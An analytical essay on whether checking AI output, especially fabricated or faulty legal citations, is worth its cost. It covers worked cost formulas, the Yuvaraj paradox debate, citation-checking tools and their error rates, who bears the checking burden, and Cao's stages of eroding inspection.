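Legal experiments have mostly timed people using AI to review documents, rather than people checking briefs that AI wrote. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt cases that the defendant hadn't contested. It also describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students. AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time they needed by 30% without a measured drop in quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. That fits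 the medical results, since highlighting directs readers to the original text and a summary gives them a second text to check.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple formula combines the costs of checking with the costs of what it misses:

```
net value = time saved − checking time
            − (probability of an error × miss rate × loss)
```

All the terms have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. Suppose a lawyer uses AI to write a brief with 25 citations. These inputs are illustrative, not measured:

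- The lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour. AI saves 12 hours, or $2,400, including any reading the lawyer would have done to write the brief alone.
- Each citation has a 2% chance of a serious fault. The chance that the brief has at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.
- Looking up a citation takes one minute. This check misses 70% of faults, because most faulty citations refer to real cases.
- Reading a case takes 15 minutes, and this check misses 10% of faults.
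- A fault that gets through costs the lawyer $10,000.

```
Lookup only:      $2,400 − $83    − (0.40 × 0.70 × $10,000) = −$483
Every case read:  $2,400 − $1,250 − (0.40 × 0.10 × $10,000) =  $750
```

Looking up all 25 citations takes only 25 minutes, but a lawyer who only looks them up is worse off on average than one who writes the brief without AI. Reading every case is the better choice, even though it uses up about half the time that AI saved.

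For an internal memo, where an error might cost only $1,000, lookup becomes the better check, worth $2,037 compared with $1,110 for reading. The same figures apply if an error still costs $10,000 but a better model cuts the chance of a faulty citation from 40% to 4%. At the original 40%, reading is worth the extra time only if an error would cost more than about $4,900. If each case takes 30 minutes to read, AI isn't worth using for this brief with either check.

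The formula assumes that a brief written without AI has no errors, which biases the comparison against AI. It also leaves out the time needed to fix any errors the check finds, and any costs to people other than the lawyer.

### Yuvaraj's paradox and its critics

Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Austin (2026), in a blog post with the same title, expresses the idea as a formula in which the net value of AI equals efficiency gains minus verification costs.

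His argument rests on lawyers' duties to be honest and not to mislead the court. His commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* applies the argument to research, drafting and document review, and calls it a hypothesis. He also argues that mistakes become more serious as people trust AI more, which makes checking more important.

Better models might not save lawyers much time, because lawyers have a duty to check. In the example, looking up the cases is cheaper than reading them when the model gives few faulty citations. But courts expect lawyers to read every case they cite, however rarely the model is wrong.

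In *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critic on the Canadian legal website Slaw objects that Yuvaraj gives no timings to show that checking cancels out the gains. The critic points out that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is quicker than starting from nothing. Yuvaraj's 28-page paper also has only one paragraph on lawyers who never go to court.

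A lawyer with more than thirty years' experience replied in the comments that checking a made-up case is obviously slower than checking a real one, because the search never succeeds, and that someone also has to look for what the AI left out. But even this lawyer, who was defending Yuvaraj, thought the paradox applied only in certain situations.

The critic is right about the missing data but doesn't supply timings for the opposite view either. The Kyoto trial comes closer to providing the data both sides need, and it suggests that the answer can differ between two documents about the same patient. An article in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that checking takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. A lawyer who asks a model to shorten her own letter can check the result by reading it once, but if she asks for the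 law on an unfamiliar question, she may have to do most of the research herself.

### Whether checking can keep up with writing

The same problem may get worse across a whole field as AI makes text easier to produce. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) argues that AI has removed much of the writing effort that used to keep unreliable papers out of science, but that readers still have to work out which evidence supports which claim and what the author has assumed. An author writes the argument once, but everyone who checks it has to repeat this work.

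Ma doubts that better AI would be enough to solve the problem. Paper mills could keep using unreliable models even if good ones were available. A better writing model also lets one person produce many more papers at little extra cost, but a better checking model still has to process each one.

Automated checkers are a test of this argument, because they have made checking for existence errors about as easy as writing. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free program that checks a paper's references in seconds on an ordinary laptop, without an internet connection. Such programs still miss errors. In a test by *CiteAudit*, GPTZero's checker missed 129 of 467 faulty references from real papers, or 28%. The faulty references included real papers cited with wrong details, and the researchers who ran the test had built a rival tool.

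Automated support checks are cheap too. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) estimates that each citation costs just over one US cent to check, mostly for searching the full text of the cited paper. A person paid $30 an hour, working at the speed of Fan and colleagues' annotators, would cost between $1.25 and $2.50 per claim. But the best automated set-up scored only 0.69 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.75 when people had reworded the claims and picked out the evidence. The researchers recommend the method only for deciding what an expert should look at first. *RefVerifier* (2026), a similar tool, takes a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, with a reported 71% agreement on its verdicts.

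For legal citations, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, and added some real AI errors. They gave the models access to search tools:

| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 raised about 14 or 15 false alarms for every ten errors it found. The ratio would probably be worse in ordinary use, where a smaller share of citations is likely to be faulty than the roughly one quarter in the full test collection. GPT-5 found 83.2% of misdescribed rulings but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts had no more than two citations.

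Ma is therefore right about people's time but not about computing costs. Software can check a citation for about a cent, but people still have to investigate the citations it flags and find the errors it misses. Formal proofs are the main exception, because people using a proof checker only have to read the statement and its definitions.

The amount to check may also grow with newer models. When Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight default models from ChatGPT's free version, the newer ones cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The share of citations that were invented or had mismatched names fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

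Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author would do this work once, and each reader could then check a small part of the argument. The blueprint is still only a prototype. A careless author could have a model draw a convincing diagram, but a reader might find a missing link more easily in a diagram than in prose.

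### Who bears the cost

The lawyer in the example saves $1,167 worth of time by looking up the citations instead of reading the cases. If the opposing lawyer and a court clerk then read all 25 cases, each spends $1,250 worth of time at the same hourly rate. One judge, quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, complained that fabricated citations "have required this court to spend excessive time". Taxpayers pay for that time, and other people wait longer for their cases.

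Courts can pass the cost back to the author, as the fee award in *Couvrette* did. The Oregon Court of Appeals has warned in a notice that anyone who files fabricated authorities may have to pay the other side's legal fees or lose the appeal. The notice also covers real cases cited for unrelated rules.

The usual penalties may still be too small to make lawyers read the cases they cite. In the example, reading is worth the money only if an error would cost more than about $4,900, but the median penalty in Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers was $3,000. Lawyers are also penalized only if a judge notices the error. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may deter more carelessness than the fine does.

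People without lawyers have less money to spend on checking. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases routinely charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, a free database covers most decisions, so a tribunal could reasonably describe the task as "a simple search on CanLII". *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who got legal advice from AI, found that most didn't mention checking the advice before they acted on it. Some may have checked without saying so, but anyone who didn't check bore the whole risk.

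In research, much of the checking falls to peer reviewers. *Testing Our Foundations* argues that conferences shouldn't expect them to check every reference by hand. Instead, software should flag suspicious references before review and return them to the authors, who would then have to check their own citations. Someone would still have to look closely, because 17 of the invented references in that study combined a real title with the wrong authors, venue or year.

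Programmers spend time reviewing AI code, and users suffer from the faults the programmers miss. In medicine, the doctor spends time editing the AI-drafted note, but the patient bears most of the harm from any remaining error. Patients rarely get to check the draft, even though they may be the only other people who remember the conversation.

### Four stages of erosion

People who bear the cost of checking may stop if they get too little in return. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, proposes that an evaluator, such as an editor or a client, will inspect work only while this condition holds:

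```
reliability of inspection × quality gap ≥ cost of inspection
```

The quality gap is the difference in value between work based on long human learning and work that took little of it. As AI output comes to look more like expert work, inspection becomes less reliable or more expensive. Once evaluators stop inspecting, they reward both kinds of work equally, and people who spent years learning can't compete on price. Cao places four fields at different stages of this process:

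| Stage | Field | Cao's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking is intact | Clinical medicine | Errors can harm patients, so doctors still review AI drafts |
| 2. Penalties keep checking going | Law | Sanctions make it more expensive to skip the check than to do it |
| 3. Volume overwhelms checking | Academic publishing | Reviewers can't inspect everything that arrives |
| 4. Rewards ignore the source | Online platforms | Platforms pay for views and clicks, however people made the work |

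The evidence is strongest for the third stage. The number of papers looking for a link between one factor and one health outcome in NHANES, an American health survey, rose about 47-fold around the time that language models became widely available. In software, the volunteers behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that about 20% of the security flaw reports they received in 2025 were written by AI. Only about 5% of all the reports were valid, and the lead developer considered no longer paying for reports.

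Cao is probably too optimistic about medicine and law. Doctors still review AI notes, but nobody knows how many errors they miss. Cao writes that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs before filing them, yet Vaquill counted more American cases involving lawyers in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Cao's comparison of four fields doesn't show that checking erodes in stages, because it doesn't follow any one field over time. Online platforms paid for attention long before language models existed. Cao is also mainly concerned with whether evaluators can recognise work based on human learning, which is different from spotting mistakes, since an expert can cite the wrong page and a model can write a correct brief.

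One of Cao's warnings also applies to mistakes. Junior lawyers, doctors and programmers learn to judge work partly by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over. If fewer of them get that practice, fewer people will be able to check AI's work, and their time will cost more.

Free reference checkers make citations easier to verify, and authors have a reason to use these tools when conferences reject papers over invented references.
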